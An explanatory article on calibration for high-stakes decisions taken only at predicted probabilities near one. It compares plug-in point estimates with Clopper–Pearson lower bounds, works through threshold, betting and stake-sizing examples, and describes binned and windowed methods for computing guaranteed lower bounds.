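# Conservative and point-estimate calibration for high-stakes decisions taken only at high predicted confidence

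## What does it mean to act only on a predicted probability near one?

Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often its predictions come true. A weather model that gives an 80% chance of rain is calibrated at that value if it rains on 80% of the days given that forecast. Some actions are worth taking only when the probability of being right, or of doing no harm, is very close to one. A decision-maker has to estimate that probability from a limited number of past cases, and can then act on either the best single estimate or a figure low enough that it seldom exceeds the true probability. When past cases are few, the two policies often lead to opposite decisions.

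Allikivi, Järve and Kull (2024), in *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification*, illustrate the problem with a self-driving car. A model uses camera images to estimate the probability that the road ahead is clear. Driving faster gets the car to its destination sooner if the road is clear, but does far more damage if there is an obstacle. In the simplest case, the car can either speed up or carry on slowly, and speeding up makes sense only if the probability of a clear road is extremely high.

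### Scores, calibrated probabilities and abstention

A model's output number is its score, and a score of 0.99 need not mean a 99% chance that the prediction is correct. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, trace the overconfidence of many neural networks to overfitting: training drives the probabilities on the training examples very close to one, regardless of how accurate the network is on new examples. Scores can also be too low. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, tested models that return probabilities over a list of possible answers for software to act on. They found one hosted model so systematically underconfident that, when some errors were worse than others, using its probabilities could give worse results than taking its top answer.

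The calibrated probability is the true frequency of the event among all cases that receive the same score. Write s(X) for the score of a case X, and let Y be 1 if the road is clear and 0 if it is not. The calibrated probability at score z is then

c(z) = P(Y = 1 | s(X) = z),

and a model is perfectly calibrated when c(z) = z at every score. This is a property of groups of cases. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, collected the answers of Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options described in text, on 1,000 Portuguese requests. Jev gave 728 of its answers a probability of 1.00, and 724 of those were correct. Since Jev rounds to two decimals, 1.00 stands for anything from 0.995 up, and four errors in 728 fit that reading well. But nothing in the score told the four wrong answers apart from the 724 right ones.

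Estimating c(z) requires a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used in training and that come from the same source as the cases the system will handle. For the car, these would be images, each with a record of whether the road was clear. An engineer takes the cases with a given score and counts how many turned out well. Few cases share exactly the same score unless the model rounds its scores, as Jev does, so most methods pool neighbouring scores or assume that c(z) follows a smooth or rising curve.

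When the probability is not high enough, the system abstains and falls back on some safer default. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) dates the study of abstention to 1970. The default depends on the setting. In an example from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), an autopilot can disengage and alert the driver. Park and colleagues' robot stops and asks a human for help, and a language model can reply that it does not know. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) considers automated pipelines with no human to ask. A safety filter in such a pipeline must still handle an uncertain input, and the cautious choice is to block it.

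### Where the action threshold comes from

How high is high enough depends on the stakes. Suppose that a right action gains G and a wrong one loses L, both measured against abstaining, which counts as zero. If the calibrated probability of being right is p, the expected gain from acting is

pG − (1 − p)L.

Acting has a positive expected value exactly when p, the probability of success, is above the action threshold t = L/(L + G), where L is the loss from a mistake and G is the gain from a success. With G = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 99/100 = 0.99. With L = 999 it is 0.999, so each further nine corresponds to roughly a tenfold rise in the loss relative to the gain.

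The formula is an instance of a general principle that Elkan (2001) states in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: given the probability of each outcome, choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive a version for a doctor who weighs the profit from treating a sick patient against the loss from treating a healthy one. *The threshold model revisited* sets out an older medical version, Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, using four utilities, one for each combination of treating or not treating a patient who does or does not have the disease. Setting the expected utilities of treating and not treating equal gives the same threshold. G is then how much treatment helps a sick patient, and L how much it harms a healthy one, each compared with not treating. It matters that G and L are differences, because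 abstaining usually has a cost of its own. Brom and Weigang include that cost in their rule. If sending a case to a human reviewer costs C_r and a wrong automatic action costs C_e, software should act alone when the predicted probability is above 1 − C_r/C_e. Compared with review, a right automatic action saves C_r and a wrong one adds C_e − C_r, and with those values for G and L the two formulas agree. If a mistake costs as much as a hundred reviews, the threshold is again 0.99.

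One can also start from a threshold and work out the stakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests for language models announce a confidence target t and a matching penalty. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 9 at t = 0.9, and 99 at t = 0.99. Under the usual all-or-nothing marking, mistakes carry no penalty, so guessing is always worth it.

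Deciding whether to act requires knowing only whether the probability p is at least the threshold t. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule, the classical 1970 rule for when a classifier should abstain. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A lower bound on p can therefore be a candidate for making the decision, because if the bound is at least t, so is p.

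### Acceptance rate and accepted-error rate

All this assumes that someone can specify G and L. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that people can do so in many applications, and give a car's autopilot as an example. They instead fix a tolerable error rate directly. The acceptance rate (coverage in many papers) is the share of cases on which the system acts, and the accepted-error rate (selective risk in many papers) is the share of those cases it gets wrong. Raising the cut-off on the score usually lowers both. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and it classified about 93.5% of the validation images correctly. With a cut-off chosen to keep the accepted-error rate under 1%, it answered on 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

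A limit on the accepted-error rate is a weaker requirement than a threshold on each score, because a system can meet the limit even when some of its scores fall below the threshold. Suppose a system acts on 900 cases with a calibrated probability of 0.999 and on 100 cases with one of 0.95. It makes 5.9 errors per 1,000 actions on average, which is below 1%. But with G = 1 and L = 99, each of the 100 lower-probability cases has an expected result of 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4. The system would do better not to act on those cases, but the overall error rate does not show this.

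### Fifty correct cases out of fifty

Suppose 50 cases in the car's calibration set share the score in question, and the road was clear in every one. There are at least three reasonable values for the calibrated probability.

The observed frequency is 50/50 = 1.00. The Laplace estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before dividing, which gives 51/52, or about 0.981. It is the average value of the probability for someone who began by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Both numbers are point estimates, single best guesses of the calibrated probability. The third number is a lower bound. If the true probability were p, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be p^50, and this chance falls to 5% at p = 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.942. For any smaller p, a perfect record would be an even rarer stroke of luck, so 0.942 is a lower bound with 95% confidence.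 (The general method, which also handles records with some failures in them, goes by the name of Clopper and Pearson.)

| Number computed from 50 out of 50 | Value | Expected gain per action if the value were true (G = 1, L = 99) | Speed up at t = 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 1.000 | +1.00 | Yes |
| Laplace estimate | 0.981 | −0.92 | No |
| 95% lower bound | 0.942 | −4.82 | No |

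The plug-in rule is to act when the point estimate is at least t. The name comes from *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025), which considers an airline deciding whether to cancel flights because of a storm forecast. Ideally, the airline would compare the calibrated probability with the threshold, but it doesn't know that probability, so it plugs in the forecast instead. The plug-in rule is a family of rules, one for each way of estimating the probability. As the table shows, the car speeds up if its engineers plug in the observed frequency and stays slow if they plug in the Laplace estimate. The lower-bound rule is to act when the lower bound is at least t.

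Fifty correct predictions out of 50 are weak evidence that a group's calibrated probability is 0.999 rather than 0.97. A group at 0.97 produces such a record 22% of the time, and each action on it loses 2 on average. A group at 0.999 produces it 95% of the time, and each refusal to act forgoes an expected gain of 0.9. Because the record is the same in both cases, the plug-in rule with the observed frequency accepts both groups and the lower-bound rule rejects both.

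The plug-in and lower-bound rules can disagree even with hundreds of cases. Of Jev's 728 answers, 724 were correct, which gives an observed frequency of 0.9945 and a Laplace estimate of 0.993. At t = 0.99, either version of the plug-in rule would accept all 728. Brom and Weigang report an exact 95% interval of 0.9860 to 0.9985 for the same answers. Because the lower end is below 0.99, a lower-bound rule would send all of them to a reviewer.

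The 95% in these bounds is easy to confuse with the 99% in the threshold. The threshold applies to individual cases, so at t = 0.99 at most one action in a hundred should go wrong within a score group. The 95% comes from the bound's failure probability, δ = 0.05, which is the largest permitted chance of drawing a calibration set so favourable that the bound exceeds the true calibrated probability.

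### Why being right on average is not enough

Ordinary calibration methods aim to be accurate on average, and many succeed, yet they can still be wrong on any one calibration set. Allikivi and colleagues show this with a simulation, because the true c(z) is known only in simulations. They fixed one true curve, drew 100 calibration sets from it, and applied isotonic calibration, a common method that fits a rising staircase to the labels. The average of the 100 fitted staircases was close to the true curve, while each single staircase was too high at some scores and too low at others. An unbiased method's errors cancel out over many calibration sets, but the engineer has only one set and can't tell from it whether the estimate is too high or too low at the score that matters.

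Allikivi and colleagues then repeated the exercise with 100 different true curves, all between 0.9 and 1, using 500 calibration sets of 10,000 cases for each curve. At a randomly chosen position, isotonic calibration gave too high a value 55% of the time. Logistic calibration, which fits an S-shaped curve instead of a staircase, did so 50% of the time. These rates are roughly what we should expect from methods that treat overestimates and underestimates alike. They propose cautious calibration instead, which keeps estimates on the low side at every score.

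Small errors matter so much here because they can move a forecast across the threshold and reverse the decision. Rossellini and colleagues construct an extreme case in which three quarters of all days are good, and a forecast gives a 0.74 chance of a good day before every good day and 0.76 before every bad one. The forecast is always within 0.01 of the overall frequency of 0.75, yet with a threshold of 0.75, the plug-in rule acts on every bad day and on no good day. Real forecasts rarely behave this way, but the example shows that a small average error does not guarantee good decisions.

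A guarantee can have the same gap. Park and colleagues point out that a guarantee on the expected calibration error does not cover individual predictions, so they ask for intervals that hold for all score groups at once with probability 1 − δ. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) warns against presenting a guarantee on the average risk as if it held with high probability for the calibration set at hand. It adds that rules built on confidence bounds, which give the stronger guarantee, may reject many correct predictions. Such rules can even reject everything. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which a language model answers only above a confidence cut-off whose error bound meets a set limit, and abstains on every question if no cut-off qualifies.

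Some systems use the probability of harm instead of the probability of safety. The two add up to one, so an upper bound of 0.01 on harm is a lower bound of 0.99 on safety. The same calibration set and calculation give both bounds, so results for one apply to the other. Messoudi and Mansar limit the share of harmful inputs among those that a filter lets through, and apply the same approach to discarding documents from a search. Across six datasets, simple ways of choosing the cut-off, such as taking the model's scores at face value, exceeded the limit in about half of the settings where the error could be measured. Learn then Test, a procedure that accepts a cut-off only if a statistical test on the calibration set supports it, exceeded the limit in 7.8%.

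## When does overestimating a probability near one cost more than underestimating it?

Overestimating its chance of being right can lead a system to act when it should abstain, and underestimating it can do the reverse. If the stake is fixed and the only choice is whether to act, a small overestimate and an equally small underestimate do about the same harm. If the system stakes more as its confidence rises, overestimates do more harm than underestimates, and many times more in some cases when the probability is close to one.

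### When the stake is fixed

With G = 1 and L = 99, the expected gain from acting on a case with calibrated probability p simplifies to 100(p − 0.99), against zero for abstaining. The regret of a decision is how far its expected result falls short of the best available one, so a wrong choice in either direction has a regret of

100|p − 0.99|.

A car that speeds up at p = 0.98 loses 1 on average, the same amount that a car forgoes by staying slow at p = 1. Rothblum and Yona (2022) derive the general form of this quantity in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*. For a model that gives every case the same score, the loss from a wrong decision is |p − t|/(1 − t) at any threshold t above one half.

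The car needs a probability of 0.99 and not 0.5 because a mistake loses 99 times as much as a success gains. Since the threshold already accounts for that ratio, lowering the estimate for the same reason counts the loss twice.

Overestimates and underestimates still differ in how much they can lose, because the true probability can be at most 0.01 above the threshold but up to 0.99 below it. Wrongly refusing therefore forgoes at most 1, while wrongly acting can lose up to 99. This difference matters only when the estimation errors are large. Suppose a system's cases have calibrated probabilities spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. If every estimate is 0.01 too high, or every estimate is 0.01 too low, the average regret is 0.05 per case. If the errors are 0.05 instead, the average regret rises to 1.25 for overestimates but stays at 0.05 for underestimates, because underestimating by 0.01 already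 makes the system refuse every case.

The answer also depends on how the cases' probabilities are distributed. If every case had a calibrated probability of 0.999, overestimating it would do no harm, while a system that underestimated it and refused 10,000 cases would forgo a net gain of 9,000.

### When the stake grows with confidence

Allikivi and colleagues also let the car choose how fast to go. If it takes a level of risk ξ, it gains ξ when the road is clear and loses ξ^l when there is an obstacle, where l is a constant above 1 that sets how steeply the losses rise. They chose this function for its simplicity and concede that the real gains and losses from speed are hard to define.

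At calibrated probability c, the expected outcome is

cξ − (1 − c)ξ^l.

Raising ξ slightly adds to the expected gain at the rate c and to the expected loss at the rate l(1 − c)ξ^(l−1). The best stake is the one at which these two rates are equal:

ξ = (c/(l(1 − c)))^(1/(l−1)).

With l = 2, this is c/(2(1 − c)), or half the odds of success. If c is 0.98, the best stake is 24.5 and the expected outcome is about 12.0. A car that estimates 0.97 stakes 16.2, and its expected outcome is 10.6. A car that estimates 0.99 stakes 49.5, and its expected outcome is 0.98 × 49.5 − 0.02 × 49.5², or about −0.5. Underestimating c by 0.01 therefore lowers the expected outcome by 1.4, while overestimating it by 0.01 lowers the expected outcome by 12.5.

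| True probability | Best stake | Outcome with the exact value | Outcome with an estimate 0.01 too low | Outcome with an estimate 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.98 | 24.5 | 12.0 | 10.6 | −0.5 |
| 0.985 | 32.8 | 16.2 | 13.5 | −50.5 |

The stake depends on the odds, which depend mostly on the chance of failure. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the chance of failure and roughly doubles the stake, while going from 0.98 to 0.97 cuts the stake by only a third. Doubling the best stake eliminates the entire expected net gain, because the gain doubles while the loss quadruples, whereas halving the best stake keeps three quarters of the net gain.

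For an estimate ĉ, the shortfall from the best outcome at l = 2 works out as

(ĉ − c)²/(4(1 − c)(1 − ĉ)²).

When the error is tiny compared with 1 − c, overestimating and underestimating cost nearly the same, and the cost grows with the square of the error. Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, find this squared relation in several simple betting models. In one of them, two friends bet at the midpoint of their estimates, and each friend's average result depends on the difference between the variances of their errors. But Aldous and Bruss exclude probabilities close to 0 or 1. This matters here because, in the formula, the cost of an overestimate grows without limit as ĉ approaches one and 1 − ĉ shrinks towards zero.

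An estimate of exactly 1 has no finite best stake, and the observed frequency gives that estimate in the example of 50 correct cases out of 50. For the same record, the Laplace estimate gives a stake of 25.5 and the 95% lower bound gives 8.1.

An overestimate also does less harm when l is larger, because the chosen stake responds less to the estimate, even though losses rise more steeply. With l = 3 and c = 0.98, the exact value yields 2.6, an estimate of 0.97 yields 2.5, and an estimate of 0.99 yields 1.8, which is still a gain. With l = 1.5, the exact value yields 349 and an estimate of 0.99 yields −1,481. A cap on the stake also limits the harm. If the car with l = 2 can never stake more than 30, an estimate of 0.99 yields 11.4 instead of −0.5. A severe penalty for mistakes is therefore not enough to make overestimates near one ruinous unless the stake also rises quickly with the estimate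 and has no firm ceiling.

### Measuring errors against the distance to one

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, argue that a calibration error at a score c should be judged relative to 1 − c, the failure rate the score implies. If a score of 0.55 is 0.05 too high, the real failure rate is 0.50 instead of 0.45. If a score of 0.95 is 0.05 too high, the real failure rate is 0.10 instead of 0.05, twice what the score implies. The expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between scores and observed frequencies, gives both errors the same weight.

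Their alternative counts each wrong prediction as 1/(1 − score) and each correct one as 0, then averages over all predictions. A calibrated model gets about 1. A single mistake at a score of 0.9999 among 1,000 predictions gives 10, because a calibrated model would make about one such mistake in 10,000 predictions at that score. Jev's four errors in 728 answers give 1.1 if its rounded score of 1.00 stands for 0.995, and 5.5 if it stands for 0.999. A user who stakes more at 0.999 than at 0.995 therefore needs the unrounded score.

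They also prove that the expected calibration error can be below 1/N, for N predictions, while their own measure is arbitrarily large. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, a 2025 paper, describes the expected calibration error as an upper bound, though a loose one, on what a decision-maker loses by trusting the forecasts. The two results are compatible because an upper bound of that kind needs payoffs with a limited range, as with a fixed stake. If the stake can grow without limit, one confident mistake can cause an arbitrarily large loss while barely changing the average error.

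### Evidence from betting

Betting is the best-studied real case of a stake that grows with confidence. In 1956, J. L. Kelly published a rule for choosing the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run. For a contract that costs q and pays 1 if an event with probability p happens, the rule is to stake a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of the bankroll.

If a contract costs 0.97 on an event with a true probability of 0.98, the rule stakes a third of the bankroll. After 1,000 independent bets of this kind, a typical bankroll is about seven times its original size. A bettor who estimates 0.97 sees no advantage, doesn't bet and keeps the original sum. A bettor who estimates 0.99 stakes two thirds each time and typically ends up with about 14% of the original sum. The overestimate lowers the growth rate about twice as much as the underestimate does. The gap is smaller than in the car example,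 but a bettor who estimates 1.00 stakes everything and loses it all at the first failure.

Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, notes that using estimates in place of true probabilities leads to overbetting, which raises risk and lowers returns. The most popular remedy is to stake a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule prescribes. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, describe how Bill Benter, who built a computer-based system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, did this to reduce his sensitivity to estimation errors. They also had AI agents bet through a season of English football. They tested leading models from early 2026, all of which lost money on average, and only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit. They partly blame the agents' poor handling of estimation error. But the odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%,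 so the losses alone do not show how much damage the stakes did.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, isolate the effect of the stakes better. They replayed 58 trades that their AI agent had proposed on Polymarket, a prediction market, changing the amounts staked but not the forecasts. Staking $10 on every trade lost 10.7%. Dividing the same $580 total in proportion to the agent's perceived advantage on each trade lost 55.5%, because the most money went on forecasts that were confident and wrong.

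The sample is small, and the stakes followed the perceived advantage over the market price, which can be large at any probability. The forecasts were also poor. Their average squared error was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. The same replay also includes evidence for variable stakes. After the agent's risk checks had removed trades for problems such as stale prices, low confidence or too little liquidity, fixed stakes lost 4.7% and a quarter of the Kelly stake gained 15.9%. Wang and colleagues use a quarter because the probability is an estimate.

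### Allowing for a known amount of miscalibration

A decision-maker may know roughly how wrong the estimates can be but not in which direction. For a fixed stake, Rothblum and Yona work out which cut-off on the estimate minimizes the worst-case regret. They first assume that every estimate lies within α of the true frequency. The best cut-off is then t, unless t is within α of 0 or 1. When t is between 1 − α and 1 − α/2, the best cut-off rises to 2t − (1 − α). When t is above 1 − α/2, the best policy is never to act.

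At t = 0.99, the cut-off therefore stays at 0.99 for any α up to 0.01. It rises to 0.995 when α is 0.015, and from 0.02 onwards the system should always abstain. The cut-off rises because the true probability can be further below 0.99 than above it. With α = 0.015 and a cut-off of 0.99, the true probability could be as low as 0.975 when the estimate is just above the cut-off, and acting would then cause a loss of 1.5. Abstaining on an estimate just below the cut-off causes a loss of at most 1, because the true probability cannot exceed 1. Raising the cut-off to 0.995 reduces the largest possible loss to 1, whether the system acts or abstains.

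The result is stricter if α limits only the average error, since a few estimates can then be very wrong. At t = 0.99, an average error above about 0.0101 makes always abstaining the best policy in the worst case. At low thresholds, the same reasoning favours acting. If a treatment is worth giving at a 5% risk of disease, a doctor who estimates the risk at 4% may still do better to treat, because missing a sick patient does far more harm than treating a healthy one.

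Rothblum and Yona tested the adjusted cut-offs on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, using a model that predicted death within six months. When the model had few training cases, the adjustment improved the balance of right and wrong treatments. With more training cases, a large α removed much of the model's benefit. The adjustment also removed the harm the model caused among patients with hypoxia (a lack of oxygen), for whom it was less well calibrated. But the version based on the largest single error often made decisions worse, even with α set to the model's actual largest error. That error tended to come from the few patients with high predicted risks, and correcting for it worsened decisions at low risks, where the model was useful. Since the model helped only at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4, the experiment supports the general idea more than any particular adjustment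 at 0.99.

All such rules need an estimate of the likely error. In Aldous and Bruss's model, a bookmaker should widen the gap between buying and selling prices as the error in the bookmaker's own estimates grows, but Aldous and Bruss doubt whether bookmakers could measure that error. An engineer with a calibration set can estimate the likely error more easily, because the number of cases limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability.

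Some forecast errors don't call for caution, however. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, also look for the policy with the best worst case, but they assume a different kind of error. Forecasts may be wrong for individual scores, as long as the average forecast is right among the cases where the plug-in rule acts and among those where it abstains. The researchers prove that under this condition, called decision calibration, no policy based on the forecasts has a better worst case than the plug-in rule. Rossellini and colleagues' constructed forecast, which led the plug-in rule to act only on bad days, fails the condition badly.

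The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Rothblum and Yona allow all the estimates to be too high at once, while Kiyani and colleagues require the errors to cancel out on each side of the threshold. The second assumption may be reasonable with plenty of data, but fifty cases are too few to establish it.

Kiyani and colleagues tested their cautious policy on forecasts with weaker guarantees. On bicycle-rental data, it lowered average utility from 0.474 to 0.463 under ordinary conditions and raised it from 0.393 to 0.412 under the conditions worst for the plug-in rule. The decisions were about how much capacity to provide and had moderate stakes, so the small loss under ordinary conditions may not carry over to thresholds near one.

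### Predicting losses before acting

Even with a fixed threshold, an operator may want to know in advance how much a policy will lose. *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao et al., 2021) studies forecasts of quantities, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The hospital books a new patient if the current one is likely enough to leave within, say, three days. Ordinary calibration requires that, across all patients together, 10% of stays fall below the forecast's 10th percentile, half fall below its median, and so on. Threshold calibration requires this separately for the patients on each side of every cut-off the hospital might choose.

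They prove that the forecasts correctly predict the average loss of every such threshold policy, whatever the losses from the two kinds of error, exactly when this condition holds. Their method finds the cut-off where the forecasts are furthest off, recalibrates the cases on each side of it, and repeats until the largest remaining error is small. On hospital records and several other datasets, it brought predicted losses closer to actual ones, and the decisions were about as good as before or slightly better.

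Sahoo and colleagues stress that predicting losses correctly does not guarantee good decisions. In the earlier example of 900 cases at 0.999 and 100 at 0.95, a model that gave every case the average probability of 0.9941 would correctly predict a total gain of 410 from acting on all of them at t = 0.99, but acting on only the 900 would gain 810.

### Which decisions have which kind of stake

Many decisions in this field are choices between two actions with fixed stakes. A safety filter lets a message through or blocks it, a language model answers or says it does not know, and software accepts a label or sends it to a reviewer. The threshold t should account for the difference in harm between wrongly acting and wrongly holding back. Lowering the probability estimate as well needs a separate justification, such as the possibility that the estimate is off by more than 1 − t.

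Stakes grow with confidence when the probability estimate also determines the size of the action, such as a car's speed or the amount of a bet or loan. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents bet on football matches, and three tended to stake more when they were more confident. The correlation between stake and confidence was 0.85 for Grok, a little over 0.5 for Gemini and ChatGPT, and −0.20 for Claude.

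For some decisions, whether an overestimate does more harm than an underestimate depends on how people use the estimate. Repeating a decision with fixed stakes 10,000 times multiplies the harm from both errors equally, so volume alone does not make overestimates worse. But if an operator lets a filter handle 1,000 messages a day without review when its estimated safety is 0.99, and 100,000 when it is 0.999, the estimate determines how many messages go unreviewed. An overestimate then sends far more messages through a filter that is less safe than the operator believes.

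## How is a guaranteed lower bound on a calibrated probability computed?

The 95% lower bound of 0.942 for 50 correct cases out of 50 comes from a method C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. It works for one group of cases that share the same calibrated probability. The later methods extend it to a range of scores, where the calibrated probability varies from case to case.

### Testing every possible probability

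Allikivi and colleagues give an example with 1,000 calibration cases, of which 999 turned out well, and a failure probability of δ = 0.01. To find the lower bound, an engineer takes a candidate value p and asks how often a group with that probability would do at least this well. Either all 1,000 cases succeed or exactly one fails, so the chance is

p^1000 + 1,000 p^999 (1 − p).

If the chance is below 1%, the engineer rejects the candidate as too low to explain the record.

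| Candidate p | Chance of at least 999 successes in 1,000 | Decision at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 0.05% | Reject |
| 0.993 | 0.7% | Reject |
| 0.994 | 1.7% | Keep |
| 0.999 | 74% | Keep |

The chance reaches 1% at p = 0.9934, which is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. Statisticians call this procedure inverting a test, because it applies the same test to every candidate value of p and sets the bound where the rejections stop.

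For s successes in n cases, the bound is the δ quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters s and n − s + 1, which most statistical software can compute directly. Beta distributions are a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. In the example, the bound is the 1% quantile of Beta(999, 2). Allikivi and colleagues print the formula with the 99% quantile, which would give 0.9998, but the 0.993 in their example comes from the 1% quantile.

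The bound is reliable because it can exceed the true probability only if the test rejects the true probability. The test does this only when the group's record is so good that the group would match or beat it at most 1% of the time. The argument uses no approximation, so it holds for samples of any size.

The bound is often more conservative than δ requires because the number of successes must be a whole number. With 50 cases and δ = 0.05, the highest possible bound is 0.942, so it can never exceed a true probability of 0.97. If the true probability is 0.94, the bound exceeds it only when all 50 cases are successes, which happens 4.5% of the time.

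### One bound for each bin

Park and colleagues pool neighbouring scores by dividing the scores into K bins before looking at the calibration set. They count the correct predictions in each bin and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval from each count.

If each of 20 bins had a 1% chance of a wrong bound, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong bound would be about 18%. Park and colleagues therefore allow each of the K bins a failure probability of only δ/K. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any bin's interval is wrong is at most K × δ/K = δ. This is called a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee.

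With K = 20 bins and δ = 0.01, each bin is allowed an error probability of 0.0005. Park and colleagues compute an upper and a lower limit, so the lower one gets half of that. A bin with 999 correct cases out of 1,000 then has a lower bound of 0.9893, compared with 0.9934 if the full δ were used for that bound. At an action threshold of 0.99, this difference changes the decision from acting to abstaining. An engineer who needs only the lower limit can use the full 0.0005 for it, which gives 0.99005, just enough to act.

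*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) uses another formula that bounds all the bins at once, based on the observed average and variance in each bin. Its margin of error shrinks quickly when nearly all the labels in a bin agree, but its constants are large. For the same bin of 1,000 cases, again with 20 bins and δ = 0.01, it gives a lower bound of 0.969.

Some kind of grouping is provably unavoidable without further assumptions. If every case has its own score, labels decided by a fair coin look just like labels that the score fixes at 0 or 1 in some unknown pattern. The calibrated probability is 0.5 at every score in the first situation and 0 or 1 in the second, so an interval that is valid in both has to be wide, however many labelled cases there are. Binning avoids the problem by estimating an average over many scores. The alternative is to assume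 something about how the calibrated probability changes with the score.

The guarantee also depends on how the engineer chooses the bins. Bins with equal numbers of cases need edges based on the calibration scores, so the same cases both set the edges and supply the counts. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove that the guarantee still holds, because once the edges are known, the cases inside a bin still behave like independent draws from that range of scores. But their proof covers only edges based on scores. Isotonic calibration chooses its steps using the labels, and its top step tends to be a lucky run of successes, so the Clopper–Pearson formula doesn't give its usual guarantee for such a step.

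### When the probability rises within a bin

Park and colleagues bound the average calibrated probability in a bin. Allikivi and colleagues object to using this figure as a bound for every case in the bin, because the calibrated probability usually rises with the score.

Suppose the calibrated probability rises evenly from 0.98 at the bottom of a bin to 1 at the top, and 9,900 of the bin's 10,000 calibration cases turn out well. The 99% lower bound on the bin's average probability is about 0.987. This bound is correct, since the average is 0.99, but more than a third of the cases have a calibrated probability below 0.987.

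Collecting more data makes this worse. With 990 successes in 1,000 cases, the bound would be about 0.980, which is roughly right even for the lowest-scored cases. As the number of cases grows, the bound approaches 0.99 and becomes too high for half of the cases in the bin. Narrower bins reduce the problem, but each one contains fewer cases.

### A separate window for each case

Allikivi and colleagues prove that a bin's bound is valid for its highest-scored case, so they use it only for that case. They sort the calibration cases by score, then count the successes among the case at position k and the m − 1 cases just below it. They compute the Clopper–Pearson bound from this window, assign it to position k, move the window up one place and repeat. The calculation takes a few seconds for 10,000 cases.

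The method assumes that the calibrated probability never falls as the score rises. Allikivi and colleagues describe this as trusting the model's ordering of the scores but not their values. Under this assumption, a new case can use the bound of the nearest calibration case with an equal or lower score.

Their theorem concerns a window whose calibrated probabilities are c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₘ, where cₘ belongs to the highest-scored case. Let T be the number of successes and B(t) the bound that follows from t successes. If cₘ is below B(t), then

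P(T ≥ t) ≤ δ.

To see why, suppose every case in the window had a calibrated probability of exactly B(t). The bound is constructed so that the chance of t or more successes would then be δ. The real probabilities are all lower, because none exceeds cₘ, which is below B(t). Lowering a case's probability can turn some successes into failures but never the reverse, so the real chance of t or more successes is at most δ.

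The bound for the highest-scored case is too high only when the number of successes reaches the smallest t for which B(t) exceeds cₘ. By the theorem, this happens in at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, had already proved the result in this form for the Clopper–Pearson bound. The argument fails if the window includes cases scored above position k, because their higher success rate could make the bound too high for k.

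The window lowers the bound wherever the calibrated probability is rising. In the example bin, where it rises from 0.98 to 1, the top case has a calibrated probability of 1 but a bound of only 0.987, because the window includes all the cases below it. A shorter window would include only cases nearer the top, but it would provide less evidence. Allikivi and colleagues tried several lengths and chose 2,000 cases, since short windows gave unstable bounds. Even 2,000 successes in a row give a bound of only 0.9977 at δ = 0.01.

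The resulting bounds can fall as the score rises, although the true probabilities are assumed not to. To remove these dips, Allikivi and colleagues work down from the highest score and reduce any bound that exceeds one at a higher score. Reducing a lower bound cannot make it wrong. Raising the bound at the higher score instead would be riskier, because it would then also depend on the bound at the lower score being right.

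The guarantee can fail if a higher score sometimes has a lower calibrated probability. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the resulting error in the bound is no more than the largest such drop. If the drop is at most 0.002, subtracting 0.002 from the bound restores the guarantee. This correction is sizeable when the threshold is 0.99, and the engineer rarely knows how large the drop is.

The assumption of a rising curve can fail at the extreme scores that matter here. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined three models that predict low birth weight, using a million births not used for training. For one model, their test rejected a rising curve at predicted risks between 0.1% and 2.7%, which correspond to predicted probabilities of 0.973 to 0.999 that a baby will not have a low birth weight. But the test needs plenty of data. In a simulation with a moderate violation, it detected the violation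 in 71% of samples of 8,192 cases but only 8% of samples of 4,096.

### Choosing among window lengths

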